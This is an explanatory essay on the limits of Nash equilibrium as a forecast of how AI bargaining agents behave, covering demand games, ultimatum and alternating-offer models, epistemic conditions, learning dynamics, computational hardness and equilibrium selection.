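# Why Nash equilibrium may be a poor predictor of how AI bargainers actually behave

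## What does Nash equilibrium predict about a bargain?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In bargaining, one of its oldest subjects, two parties can both gain by agreeing but want different agreements. Theorists try to predict which agreement they will reach, if any, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, call it the field's "default solution concept".

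Researchers have had AI systems haggle over prices and divide sums of money in tens of thousands of games, and some expect far more capable systems to negotiate over computing power, lawsuits and relations between states. Equilibrium analysis already provides a way to predict how such bargains will go.

### The bargaining problem

In a bargaining problem, the parties all gain from some agreement but prefer different agreements. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave trade between two nations and wage talks between an employer and a union as examples. Suppose a seller would accept 80 or more for a used laptop, and a buyer would pay up to 120. Those figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off. The surplus, the total gain that an agreement creates, is 40 at every such price, and the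 price determines only how they split it. At 90, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30. At 110, those gains are reversed.

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a bargaining problem as the set of payoff pairs that the two sides could agree on, together with a disagreement point, which is the pair they get if they don't agree. At least one possible agreement must be better for both sides than the disagreement point. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome, and it doesn't have to be an amount of money.

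### Best replies and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, covering every situation that might come up. A best reply is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. An equilibrium is a set of best replies that fit together: in the words of Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, "each player's strategy is optimal against those of the others". For two players with strategies s₁ and s₂, and with u₁ for the first player's payoff, the first half of the condition is

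u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(r₁, s₂) for every other strategy r₁ that player 1 could use,

and the second half is the same for player 2. The strategy s₂ in that line is the one player 2 actually uses. A player who replies perfectly to a mistaken guess about the other side does not satisfy the condition, except by luck.

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same time.

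Some games have no equilibrium in which each player simply picks an action. The theory therefore allows mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, like a poker player who bluffs one time in ten. Nash proved that, with mixing allowed, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. His proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities toward actions with higher payoffs than the current mix. A theorem of topology guarantees that the rule leaves some set of strategies unchanged, and any such set is an equilibrium. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but not how players would reach it. Milionis and colleagues point out that players who followed the proof's rule step by step would not in general settle at an equilibrium.

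### The 40/60 game

Two agents, A and B, have 100 to divide. Each demands either 40 or 60, without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for, and anything unclaimed is lost. If they add up to more, both get nothing. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

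A does best to demand 60 if B demands 40, and 40 if B demands 60, since demanding 60 as well would leave A with nothing. The same is true for B, so there are two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In one, A gets 60 and B gets 40, and in the other they swap. It is not an equilibrium for both to demand 40, because either agent could gain 20 by demanding 60 instead. It is not an equilibrium for both to demand 60 either, because either agent could get 40 instead of nothing by lowering its demand.

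In a third equilibrium, each side randomizes between demanding 40 and demanding 60. Suppose B demands 60 with probability p. Then A gets 40 for certain by demanding 40, and 60 × (1 − p) on average by demanding 60. A is willing to randomize only when these are equal, which happens at p = 1/3. The same calculation applies to B. When each side demands 60 with probability 1/3, both do so one time in nine, and the talks fail. This outcome is called miscoordination, because the two sides have committed to demands that cannot both be met.

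In the mixed equilibrium, each agent gets 40 on average, which it could have guaranteed by asking for 40. Together they lose an average of 20, about 11 from failed talks and about 9 from rounds where both ask for 40. Neither agent has a reason of its own to ask for 60 exactly a third of the time, since either demand gets it 40 on average. One third is the rate that keeps the other agent indifferent. But this is the only one of the three equilibria that treats A and B alike, and Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects its symmetries.

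The game is closely related to Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Chicken also has three equilibria. In a 2019 research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation used Chicken to model two agents who may each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives way.

So even in a game this small, knowing that the players will play an equilibrium isn't enough to predict who gets the larger share or whether they reach a deal at all. Most bargaining games have many more than three equilibria.

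### A fair division is a different idea

Nash equilibrium is easy to confuse with the Nash bargaining solution, which is a rule for dividing gains. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each bargainer, in which nobody wants to change their own strategy given what the others do. The Nash bargaining solution selects one possible outcome as the reasonable agreement, without describing any offers or demands.

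Nash derived his bargaining solution from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other available agreement should be better for both sides. If the two positions are interchangeable, the sides should gain equally. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change the settlement. The settlement should not depend on the scale used to measure either side's payoffs. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

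In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned to the goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. These gains are unequal, but the rule does give equal shares, 50 each out of 100, when the parties divide money that each values in proportion to its amount.

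No pair of demands in the 40/60 game gives each side 50, but tossing a coin over who gets 60 is worth 50 to each on average. The bargaining solution selects that coin toss, while none of the game's three equilibria gives both sides 50. To use the coin, A and B would have to agree to it first and then act on the result, and the rules of the game give them no chance to do so.

The Nash bargaining solution is nonetheless linked to Nash equilibrium. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) derives the solution twice, once from axioms and once by modeling the negotiation itself as a game with moves and strategies. Economists have continued to use the second approach. In a 2020 paper, Rasmusen derived an exact even split as the equilibrium of a game in which each side chooses how tough to be. Toughness wins a bigger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the bigger share loses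 more if talks collapse, so it has less reason to be tough.

### Ultimatums and empty threats

In the 40/60 game both players move at once, but in much real bargaining the players take turns. The simplest version of this is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. They split the sum as proposed if the second player accepts, and otherwise both get nothing.

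Nash equilibrium alone predicts little about this game. Suppose the responder plans to reject any offer under 50 out of 100. The proposer's best reply is to offer 50, and the responder loses nothing by planning this way because no lower offer arrives. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium. An offer of 80 and a plan to reject anything less also form one. *Disapproval aversion or inflated inequity acceptance?*, an experimental study in which buyers set their thresholds in advance, notes that any division of the gains can be an equilibrium outcome under those rules.

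Many of these equilibria rest on an empty threat. A responder who cares only about money will accept an offer of 10, even after planning to reject it, because the alternative is nothing. To rule out such threats, theorists use subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the ultimatum game has one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer offers as little as possible and the responder accepts. With 100 coins and a smallest offer of one coin, the proposer keeps 99 and the responder gets 1.

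Contrary to this prediction, people turn down offers below about 20 percent roughly half the time, according to the textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance*.

### Alternating offers

In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the responder can make a counteroffer. Player 1 proposes a split. If player 2 refuses, player 2 proposes one in the next round, and the players keep taking turns this way, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each player has a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives one round later. With a factor of 0.9, a payment of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now. Both players know both factors.

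The solution rests on one observation. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the responder could get by waiting, and will not succeed by offering less. Write x for the share that player 1 keeps when proposing and y for the share that player 2 keeps when proposing, with discount factors d₁ and d₂. If player 2 refuses today, the best it can look forward to is y tomorrow, worth d₂y today. Player 1 therefore offers d₂y and keeps the rest, and player 2 would reason in the same way in its own turn:

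x = 1 − d₂y and y = 1 − d₁x.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium and that the players agree in the first round. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) bases one of the games in its benchmark for AI agents on this model.

When both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 0.526 of the total, and the responder gets 0.474. The small advantage comes from going first, and it shrinks toward zero as both players become more patient. If player 2's discount factor falls to 0.8 while player 1's stays at 0.9, player 1's share as first proposer rises to 0.2/0.28, or 0.714. Player 2 accepts the remaining 0.286 because it would gain nothing by refusing. It could keep 0.357 as the next proposer, but at a discount factor of 0.8 that is worth 0.286 today.

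The more patient player gets a better deal because each side's only leverage is the threat to wait, and that threat is stronger when the player making it loses less by waiting. An impatient player would much rather settle now than in the next round, so it will accept a smaller share to do so. In equilibrium nobody actually waits, because both players can work out how the waiting would go and they settle at once on terms that reflect it. This makes the prediction unusually sharp. The players should agree on an exact split without haggling, so a single refused first offer is enough to contradict it.

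The prediction also depends heavily on the rules. If the players know the talks end after a fixed number of rounds, the last proposer can demand everything, as in the ultimatum game, and the players reason backward from there. With both discount factors at 0.9, the first proposer gets the whole sum if there is one round, 0.1 of it if there are two, 0.91 if there are three and 0.181 if there are four. As more rounds are added, the share keeps swinging up and down by smaller amounts, approaching 0.526. Shapira and colleagues ran some of their games with a known limit of twelve rounds, where the same calculation gives the first proposer 0.378.

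The ability to make commitments also changes the prediction. Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the cost approaches zero and the number of rounds grows, the proposer and responder swap predicted shares. With a common discount factor of 0.9, the responder now gets 0.526. To forecast a bargain from its equilibrium, one must therefore know the number of rounds, the order of moves and what each side can commit to, even before considering how the bargainers think.

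### When the parties have private information

In all these games, each side knows what the other wants. Real bargainers often don't, and John Harsanyi extended the theory to cover such cases. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a strategy is a rule that turns what a player privately knows into an action, and each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, given the probabilities of what they might know. Suppose the seller would accept as little as 80 for a laptop, and the buyer's limit is either 120 or 90, with equal probability. Only the buyer knows which. The seller names one price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. The buyer's best reply is to accept any price up to the limit. Asking 90 guarantees a sale and gains the seller 10. Asking 120 gains 40, but only half the time, for an average of 20. The seller therefore asks 120, and half the time the sale falls through even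 though both sides could have gained from it. So equilibrium can predict failed bargains even when neither player makes a mistake. But the seller is uncertain only about the buyer's limit, and still knows exactly how a buyer with either limit will respond to any price.

### Advice, design and forecast

People use equilibrium for at least three purposes, and success at one is weak evidence about the others. The first is giving advice. Holt and Roth imagine an adviser who tells every player in a game what to do. If the advice isn't an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring it when the others follow theirs. Telling both agents in the 40/60 game to ask for 40 is an example of such advice.

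Market designers use equilibrium as a target. The American clearinghouse that matches new doctors to hospital posts works from ranked lists, and Roth and a colleague designed its procedure so that applicants can safely list their true preferences without guessing what anyone else will do. A designer can change the rules until honesty is each applicant's best reply, and then tell the applicants so.

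A forecaster must take the rules as given and assume that the parties, without advice, will reach an equilibrium by reasoning or by adjusting to one another over time. Researchers have doubted this assumption since the concept was new. In January 1950 the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation to show that Nash equilibrium need not predict behavior well. Their game became the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated, and players often do cooperate. Holt and Roth, who generally admire the concept, report that in experiments behavior soon converges to equilibrium in some games, while equilibrium remains a poor predictor in others.

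This third use is the one in question for AI bargainers, which come in two kinds. The first kind, the language-model agent, already exists. It is a large language model set up to make, answer and accept offers. Shapira and colleagues had 13 such models, released in 2024 and early 2025, play more than 80,000 games of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion against one another. Many of the games included free-form messages alongside the offers. The forecast can be checked against what these agents do.

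The other kind is hypothetical. Future AI systems may be able to bind themselves in advance in ways other systems can verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions. Such an AI could make conditional commitments, which are promises to act in a certain way if the other side meets a stated condition. DiGiovanni's June 2026 essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes agents that each choose a program, a bargaining procedure fixed in advance that can react to the other side's procedure. One example program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Two such agents could still lock in incompatible demands, as A and B do when each asks for 60. Nobody can yet test agents like these,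 so any forecast about them rests on argument, and DiGiovanni does not assume that they will reach an equilibrium.

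## What must be true of two agents before they play an equilibrium?

Two rational agents can play the 40/60 game and both leave with nothing. Suppose A expects B to ask for 40, and B expects A to ask for 40. The best reply to a demand of 40 is 60, so both ask for 60 and the deal fails. Economists usually count an agent as rational if it does whatever is best given its beliefs, so A and B were both rational even though their beliefs were false.

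To predict a Nash equilibrium, a forecaster therefore needs some reason to think the agents will anticipate each other correctly. *Rationality and Indeterminacy* (Bicchieri, 2009) gives two possible reasons, both from the economist Ken Binmore. Each agent may be able to deduce what the other will do from what it knows about the game, even if it has never played it. Or the agents may have learned from experience what to expect.

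### How far rationality narrows things down

A can know that B is rational and still not know what B will do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently developed the idea of rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can defend it with an endless chain of beliefs in which everyone acts rationally. A can defend asking for 60 by saying that B will ask for 40, because B expects A to ask for 60, because B thinks A expects B to ask for 40, and so on without contradiction. B can defend asking for 60 in the same way, and either agent can defend asking for 40.

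Rational agents who know each other to be rational can therefore reach any of the four outcomes of the 40/60 game. If each side can instead ask for any whole number from 1 to 99, every demand is still rationalizable, because asking for x is an agent's best reply if it is sure the other will ask for 100 − x.

Rationalizability excludes some strategies. With two players, a theorist can find the ones that remain by crossing out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, then repeating this on the smaller game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the underlying result that players choose only surviving strategies if they are rational and have common belief in rationality. Common belief in rationality means that everyone believes everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this,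 and so on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection survives, so the forecast is a single outcome and the players don't need to predict each other.

Bargains rarely have such a clear solution. In an example of Bicchieri's, a seller can ask $1 or $2 for something that the buyer values at $3. We can eliminate the buyer's plan to refuse both prices because it does worse than accepting both. That leaves three plans for the buyer (accept either price, accept only $1, or accept only $2) and both prices for the seller. Even if the rules, the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, we still can't predict which price the seller will ask. Predicting $2 also requires ruling out empty threats.

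Rational players may fail to play an equilibrium even when the game has only one. Bernheim constructed a game with four strategies per player and a single equilibrium, which pays each player 3. Each player also has two other rationalizable strategies. If both players use only those and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, so both would prefer to avoid the equilibrium.

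A common defense of equilibrium is that a rational player can work out the other's choice by imagining itself in the other's position. Pearce, quoted in DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, replied that this assumes there is only one rational choice to find. DiGiovanni expects rational AIs to fall into clusters, and expects that only agents in the same cluster will be able to predict each other by introspection.

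Even two copies of one model could predict each other perfectly and still not play an equilibrium. If nothing distinguishes their roles and they don't randomize, they will make the same demand in the 40/60 game, and neither 40–40 nor 60–60 is an equilibrium. A copy that takes its own choice as a sign of the other's will prefer 40–40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who expects the other to match its choice may rationally cooperate.

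### What the two agents would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what else the agents need. They first show that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows which strategy the other has chosen, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, but the last condition is hard to meet when agents choose without seeing each other's choices.

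Their theorem for two players replaces knowledge of the other's choice with knowledge of the other's beliefs. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it gives to the other's possible actions, and a player knows something, in their sense, if it gives it probability 1. The theorem has three conditions:

- Both players know both sides' payoffs.
- Both players know that both are rational.
- Both players know both conjectures.

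If all of these hold, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The knowledge only has to be mutual, meaning both players have it. A has to know what B expects, but B doesn't have to know that A knows this.

To prove this, suppose B thinks that A might ask for 60. B knows that A is rational, knows A's payoffs and knows what A expects B to do, so 60 must be a best reply to A's conjecture. The same goes for every action that either player thinks the other might take. Each conjecture therefore contains only best replies to the other, so the two conjectures form a mixed equilibrium. The agents who each expected the other to ask for 40 must have failed to meet one of the conditions. If B had known that A expected a demand of 40, B would have known that A was about to ask for 60.

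Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions put the agents' conjectures about each other in equilibrium, but the agents can still make incompatible demands. Suppose A and B each think there is a one-third chance that the other will ask for 60, and both know this. These conjectures match the game's mixed equilibrium. Each agent can then rationally make either demand, so both may ask for 60. In Aumann and Brandenburger's model, each player picks a definite action rather than randomizing, and the one-third describes only the other player's uncertainty about that action. So even when the theorem applies, it doesn't support a forecast that talks will fail one time in nine.

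The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. As Aumann and Brandenburger note, players can blunder into an equilibrium while knowing very little. Showing that two AI agents don't know each other's conjectures therefore removes one reason to expect equilibrium, but doesn't show that they will miss it. They also give examples in which dropping any one of the conditions, or even weakening it much, means that equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

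One bargainer might know what another expects of it if it knows what data the other is relying on. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of this example. It may fit some AI agents quite well, since a company could test a widely sold model thousands of times and its rivals could do the same. It fits much less well when the agents are new, secret or recently changed.

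With three or more players, the conjectures must also be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (Ismail, 2022) studies whether players could arrive at a common prior on their own before the game, and its main result is an impossibility theorem.

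### Where correct beliefs would come from

Bicchieri objects that each player's beliefs can be internally consistent and still not fit the other player's. Equilibrium requires the beliefs to fit, but its definition doesn't explain how players would come to hold such beliefs. Bicchieri had already argued in 1995 that common knowledge of beliefs is an implausible assumption, and that it wouldn't give players correct expectations if their beliefs conflicted to begin with. Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player theorem avoids part of this criticism because it needs only mutual knowledge, but it still takes that knowledge as given.

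The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objects in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that "there is no special concept of rationality for decision making" when other agents are involved. Other agents' choices are uncertain facts about the world, like the weather. A farmer who plants before an unexpected drought is unlucky but may be perfectly rational. Likewise, an agent that misjudges its counterpart on reasonable evidence has not failed at rationality, so a forecaster cannot assume that very rational agents will have correct beliefs.

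Defenders of equilibrium can point to sources of shared expectations outside the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions history, evolution and culture as possibilities. Bernheim grants that discussing the game beforehand helps too. If the players reach a nonbinding agreement, only an equilibrium will give all of them a reason to keep to it, and once they have agreed on one they will probably play it. For A and B, that could mean agreeing that A asks for 60 and B for 40. But reaching that agreement is itself a bargain, and Bernheim admits in a footnote that the argument may beg the question.

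Bernheim also borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two locals will both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists will both go to the Empire State Building. When a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, there is no obvious place to go. Agents from different developers could have the same trouble, even if each would coordinate well with agents from its own developer.

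When agents bargain in turns, they must also keep expecting each other to be rational after a surprising move, which could otherwise change what they believe. Suppose the responder in a game of alternating offers refuses the first proposal, contrary to the subgame-perfect prediction. The proposer could treat the refusal as a slip and still expect both sides to be rational from then on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that common knowledge of this future rationality is enough to produce the subgame-perfect result in games with a fixed end and no hidden moves. It adds that the assumption becomes less natural when such deviations are frequent. After three good offers are refused, the proposer may well conclude that the responder is stubborn and raise the fourth, which would give a responder who expects this a reason to refuse the first three.

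In *Epistemic Game Theory*, a survey of results like these, Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) conclude that "equilibrium behavior cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone". They suggest that learning may be a better justification for Nash equilibrium.

### Learning from repeated play

The best-known result showing that learning can lead to equilibrium is from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Two players repeat the same game forever and see everything that happens. Each player knows its own payoffs but doesn't have to know the other's. It starts with beliefs about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game, updates them by Bayes' rule after each round, and always does what it expects to be best in the long run. The paper proves that such players eventually predict each other's behavior almost perfectly, and that their play comes to look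 like an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The proof requires that anything with a positive probability of happening in actual play also have a positive probability in each player's starting beliefs. Suppose A is certain that B asks for 60 at random, either a quarter or three quarters of the time, but B really does so half the time. A's beliefs give no chance to a long-run frequency of one half, so no amount of evidence will lead A to the right answer. A player can satisfy the condition by giving some probability, however small, to the other's true strategy. This is easy if there are few possible strategies, but much harder if the other player can react to the whole history in any way.

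Even when the condition holds, the forecast is imprecise. The theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes, and it concerns equilibria of the whole series of games. In a repeated 40/60 game, A getting 60 every time and the two players taking turns getting 60 are both equilibria. Nine years earlier, Bernheim had made the related point that players who know they will meet again are playing a new, larger game, and that settling into a pattern in its rounds need not mean reaching an equilibrium of that larger game.

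John Nachbar showed in 1997 that Kalai and Lehrer's condition on beliefs can be hard to meet. Suppose each player's beliefs are broad enough that it could learn to predict any strategy in some varied set, and the two players' sets are similar in kind. In many repeated games, at least one player's best reply to such beliefs lies outside the set that the other can learn to predict. For example, if both players can detect only simple patterns, one may do best by using a more complicated pattern, which the other will miss. Some beliefs do satisfy the condition, such as those of players who start out expecting the same equilibrium, but a forecaster then has to explain how the players coordinated their beliefs before the learning began.

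Dean Foster and Peyton Young found in 2001 that in some games, no choice of starting beliefs or learning rule lets players learn to predict each other, even if they are perfectly rational. Their players are unsure of each other's payoffs in games like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. When one player acts on a prediction, the other sees the action and may change its behavior, which makes the prediction wrong. The players keep making substantial errors for a positive fraction of the time. This result doesn't apply directly to the 40/60 game, where agents could easily settle into an equilibrium in which nobody needs to be unpredictable. But a forecaster can't assume that rational agents will learn to predict each other in every game.

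In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell dropped the assumption of perfect rationality and studied simpler rules for how players steadily adjust their strategies in response to how the others play. The rules had to be uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs but not on the other players' payoffs. Most bargainers are in this position, since a buyer doesn't know the seller's reservation value. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, non-random rule of this kind leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Later researchers found uncoupled rules that reach equilibrium by random search, but the search can take extremely long. In 2023, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that for some games no rule that maps current strategies to the next ones, coupled or uncoupled, reaches equilibrium from every starting point.

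These impossibility results rule out guarantees of convergence across all games. Agents may still converge in a particular bargain, and experiments are needed to show whether training brings them closer to equilibrium in practice. But a forecaster who predicts equilibrium play has to explain why this game and these agents are a favorable case.

A single important negotiation is unlikely to give AI bargainers enough experience to learn what to expect from each other. DiGiovanni points out that one AI could study another's past decisions, but the other made them with different beliefs, which it has been revising since, and often for lower stakes. It is therefore unclear how to extrapolate from them. An agent that can commit itself in advance may even prefer not to find out what the other will do. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, told Daniel Filan, host of the AI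 X-risk Research Podcast, that humans have had a great deal of practice against one another and successful conventions have survived. AI systems that meet for the first time may have nothing similar to rely on.

### What simple learning does reach

Some simple learning rules are guaranteed to lead to a set of outcomes, but that set is wider than the set of Nash equilibria. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done over the past rounds by following some alternative, if the other side had made the same moves. Under a rule Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, an agent calculates how much it would have gained by choosing a different action each time it had used its most recent one. It then switches with a probability proportional to that gain. The agent needs to know its own payoffs and the moves made so far, but not the other side's payoffs. If all the players use this rule,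 each one's average regret shrinks to zero.

The overall record of play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria, a concept Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose a mediator picks a pair of demands at random, using probabilities both agents know, and privately tells each agent what to ask for. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each agent does best to follow its instruction when the other does too. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator chooses the two demands independently. Tossing a coin to decide which agent asks for 60 also qualifies.

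When agents learn, their choices become linked even without a mediator, because both respond to the same history. For example, if A has recently done well by asking for 60, B has recently done badly by asking for 60, and the two adjust in opposite directions. A Nash equilibrium rules out this link because it requires each side's choice to be independent of the other's.

The 40/60 game shows how much wider the set is. A could always have earned 40 a round by asking for 40. A earned 20 more than that whenever A alone asked for 60, and 40 less whenever the two clashed by both asking for 60. For A to have no regret, the rounds in which A alone asked for 60 must be at least twice as common as the clashes, and the same must be true for B. Clashes can therefore take up at most one round in five, and they reach that limit when A alone asks for 60 in two fifths of rounds and B alone does in another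 two fifths. A forecaster who assumes Nash equilibrium would predict a failure rate of either zero or 11 percent, while one who assumes only that the agents learn to avoid regret could say it will be between zero and 20 percent.

This holds for the long-run average, but not necessarily for any one round. With more than two possible demands, the set can be even wider. Some learning rules ensure only that an agent wouldn't have done better by making one fixed demand throughout, which is a weaker guarantee.

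In two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium when averaged over time. Researchers have built very strong poker programs this way. Bargaining differs because both sides lose when talks fail, so success at poker is little evidence that the same methods will bring bargainers to an equilibrium.

### Finding an equilibrium at all

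The agents, or the forecaster, may also be unable to work out what the equilibrium is. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but may take a very long time to solve. One such problem involves a huge number of points joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One point has an arrow out and none in. If you start there and follow the arrows, you can never return to a point you have visited, so you must eventually reach an end, which is a solution. You can quickly check where any one arrow goes, but if each point's name is a string of 100 zeros and ones, there may be more than 10³⁰ points, and the path may pass through most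 of them. Nobody has found a shortcut that works in general.

A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it. A fast method for finding an equilibrium in any game would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly. "Fast" here means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

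The result is about the worst cases, so it matters little in small games. A person can solve the 40/60 game by hand, and a computer can usually solve a game with a few dozen strategies per side in moments. Some very large games are also easy to solve because of their structure. In an ultimatum game with whole-number offers from 0 to 100, the responder has 2¹⁰¹ possible plans, one for each set of offers it might accept. A theorist can still find the subgame-perfect equilibrium in a line or two by reasoning backward from the last move. Rubinstein's game can continue without limit, but a theorist can find its equilibrium by solving two equations.

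An equilibrium is more likely to be hard to compute when bargainers have private information, many issues to trade off and free-form messages to send, because there may be no small payoff table to solve and no simple way to reason backward. If no known method can compute an equilibrium in time, agents can't be expected to find it. Forecasters couldn't use it to predict behavior either, since they would have to solve the same game. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute from a payoff table, which fits with the fact that simple learners can approach them.

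Knowing that an equilibrium is hard to compute isn't enough to predict what agents will do instead. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld guessed that people who can't find an equilibrium do something "a bit in the spirit of Nash equilibrium", trying to respond well to what the other side is doing but not getting it exactly right. He thinks the equilibrium model may therefore still be useful, since the real process is much harder to describe. In the 40/60 game, however, an agent that is slightly wrong about the other side can get nothing instead of 60.

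## Which equilibrium is predicted when there are many?

Suppose A and B have all the information they need, and each aims to play its part in an equilibrium. A forecaster still has to work out which equilibrium they will play. The 40/60 game has three equilibria, and a game in which each side can ask for any amount from 0 to 100 has infinitely many.

For every x from 0 to 100, it is an equilibrium for A to ask for x and B to ask for 100 − x. Neither gains by asking for less, and asking for more would ruin the deal. A split of 99 to 1 is therefore as much an equilibrium as an even one. Both asking for 100 and getting nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only its own demand.

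The agents may also randomize. If each asks for 90 with probability 8/9 and for 10 otherwise, either demand earns 10 on average and no other demand earns more. This is also an equilibrium, and the talks fail 79 percent of the time. With more extreme pairs of demands, the failure rate approaches 100 percent. Almost any agreement, and almost any rate of failure, is therefore consistent with equilibrium play.

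### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash wrote in 1953 that the demand game generally has "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" (quoted in Duman and Trockel, 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*). To choose among them, he smoothed the game so that demands slightly above the total no longer always prevent a deal, though the risk of failure rises steeply with the excess. We can think of the smoothed game as bargaining between two agents who aren't quite sure how much there is to divide.

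Suppose A asks for 30 and B asks for 70. One more unit adds the same risk of failure whichever agent asks for it, but it raises A's share by 3.3 percent and B's by only 1.4 percent. If the risk is just high enough to stop A from asking for more, it is too high for B, who would do better to ask for less. So both are content only when their demands are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, the equal demands approach 50 each, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

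The theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called Nash's smoothing argument ingenious and mathematically sound, but added that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel proved that a differently skewed smoothing can single out any efficient split, including 30–70. Their version in effect makes the same excess demand look riskier to one player than to the other, and the player who sees more risk gets less. Nash's argument therefore yields an even split only if both players see the same risk, and two separately built agents may well see it differently.

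### Rubinstein's protocol

Rubinstein avoided the problem by specifying who makes offers and when. With known discount factors, his formula gives a single split. The offers don't have to alternate. *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures* (Mao, 2015) shows that any fixed schedule of proposers gives a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factors are constant. But other changes to the rules have drastic effects.

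One such change is to make each round of delay cost a player a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the payoff. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows that if A proposes first and waiting costs A 1 per round and B 2, A takes all 100. If the costs are swapped, A gets only 1. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) notes that in some of them the players reject offers before they agree.

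The unique answer also requires money that the players can divide as finely as they like. Suppose both discount factors are 0.995, and A and B always propose 30 for A and 70 for B and refuse anything worse. If A asks for 30.1 instead, B must choose between 69.9 now and 70 in the next round, which is worth 69.65 today. B accepts, so A gains by deviating and the strategies are not an equilibrium. If they can trade only whole coins, the least A can add is one coin, which leaves B with 69, and B would rather wait. A then can't gain by asking for more, so the 30–70 split is an equilibrium, as is every other whole-coin split.

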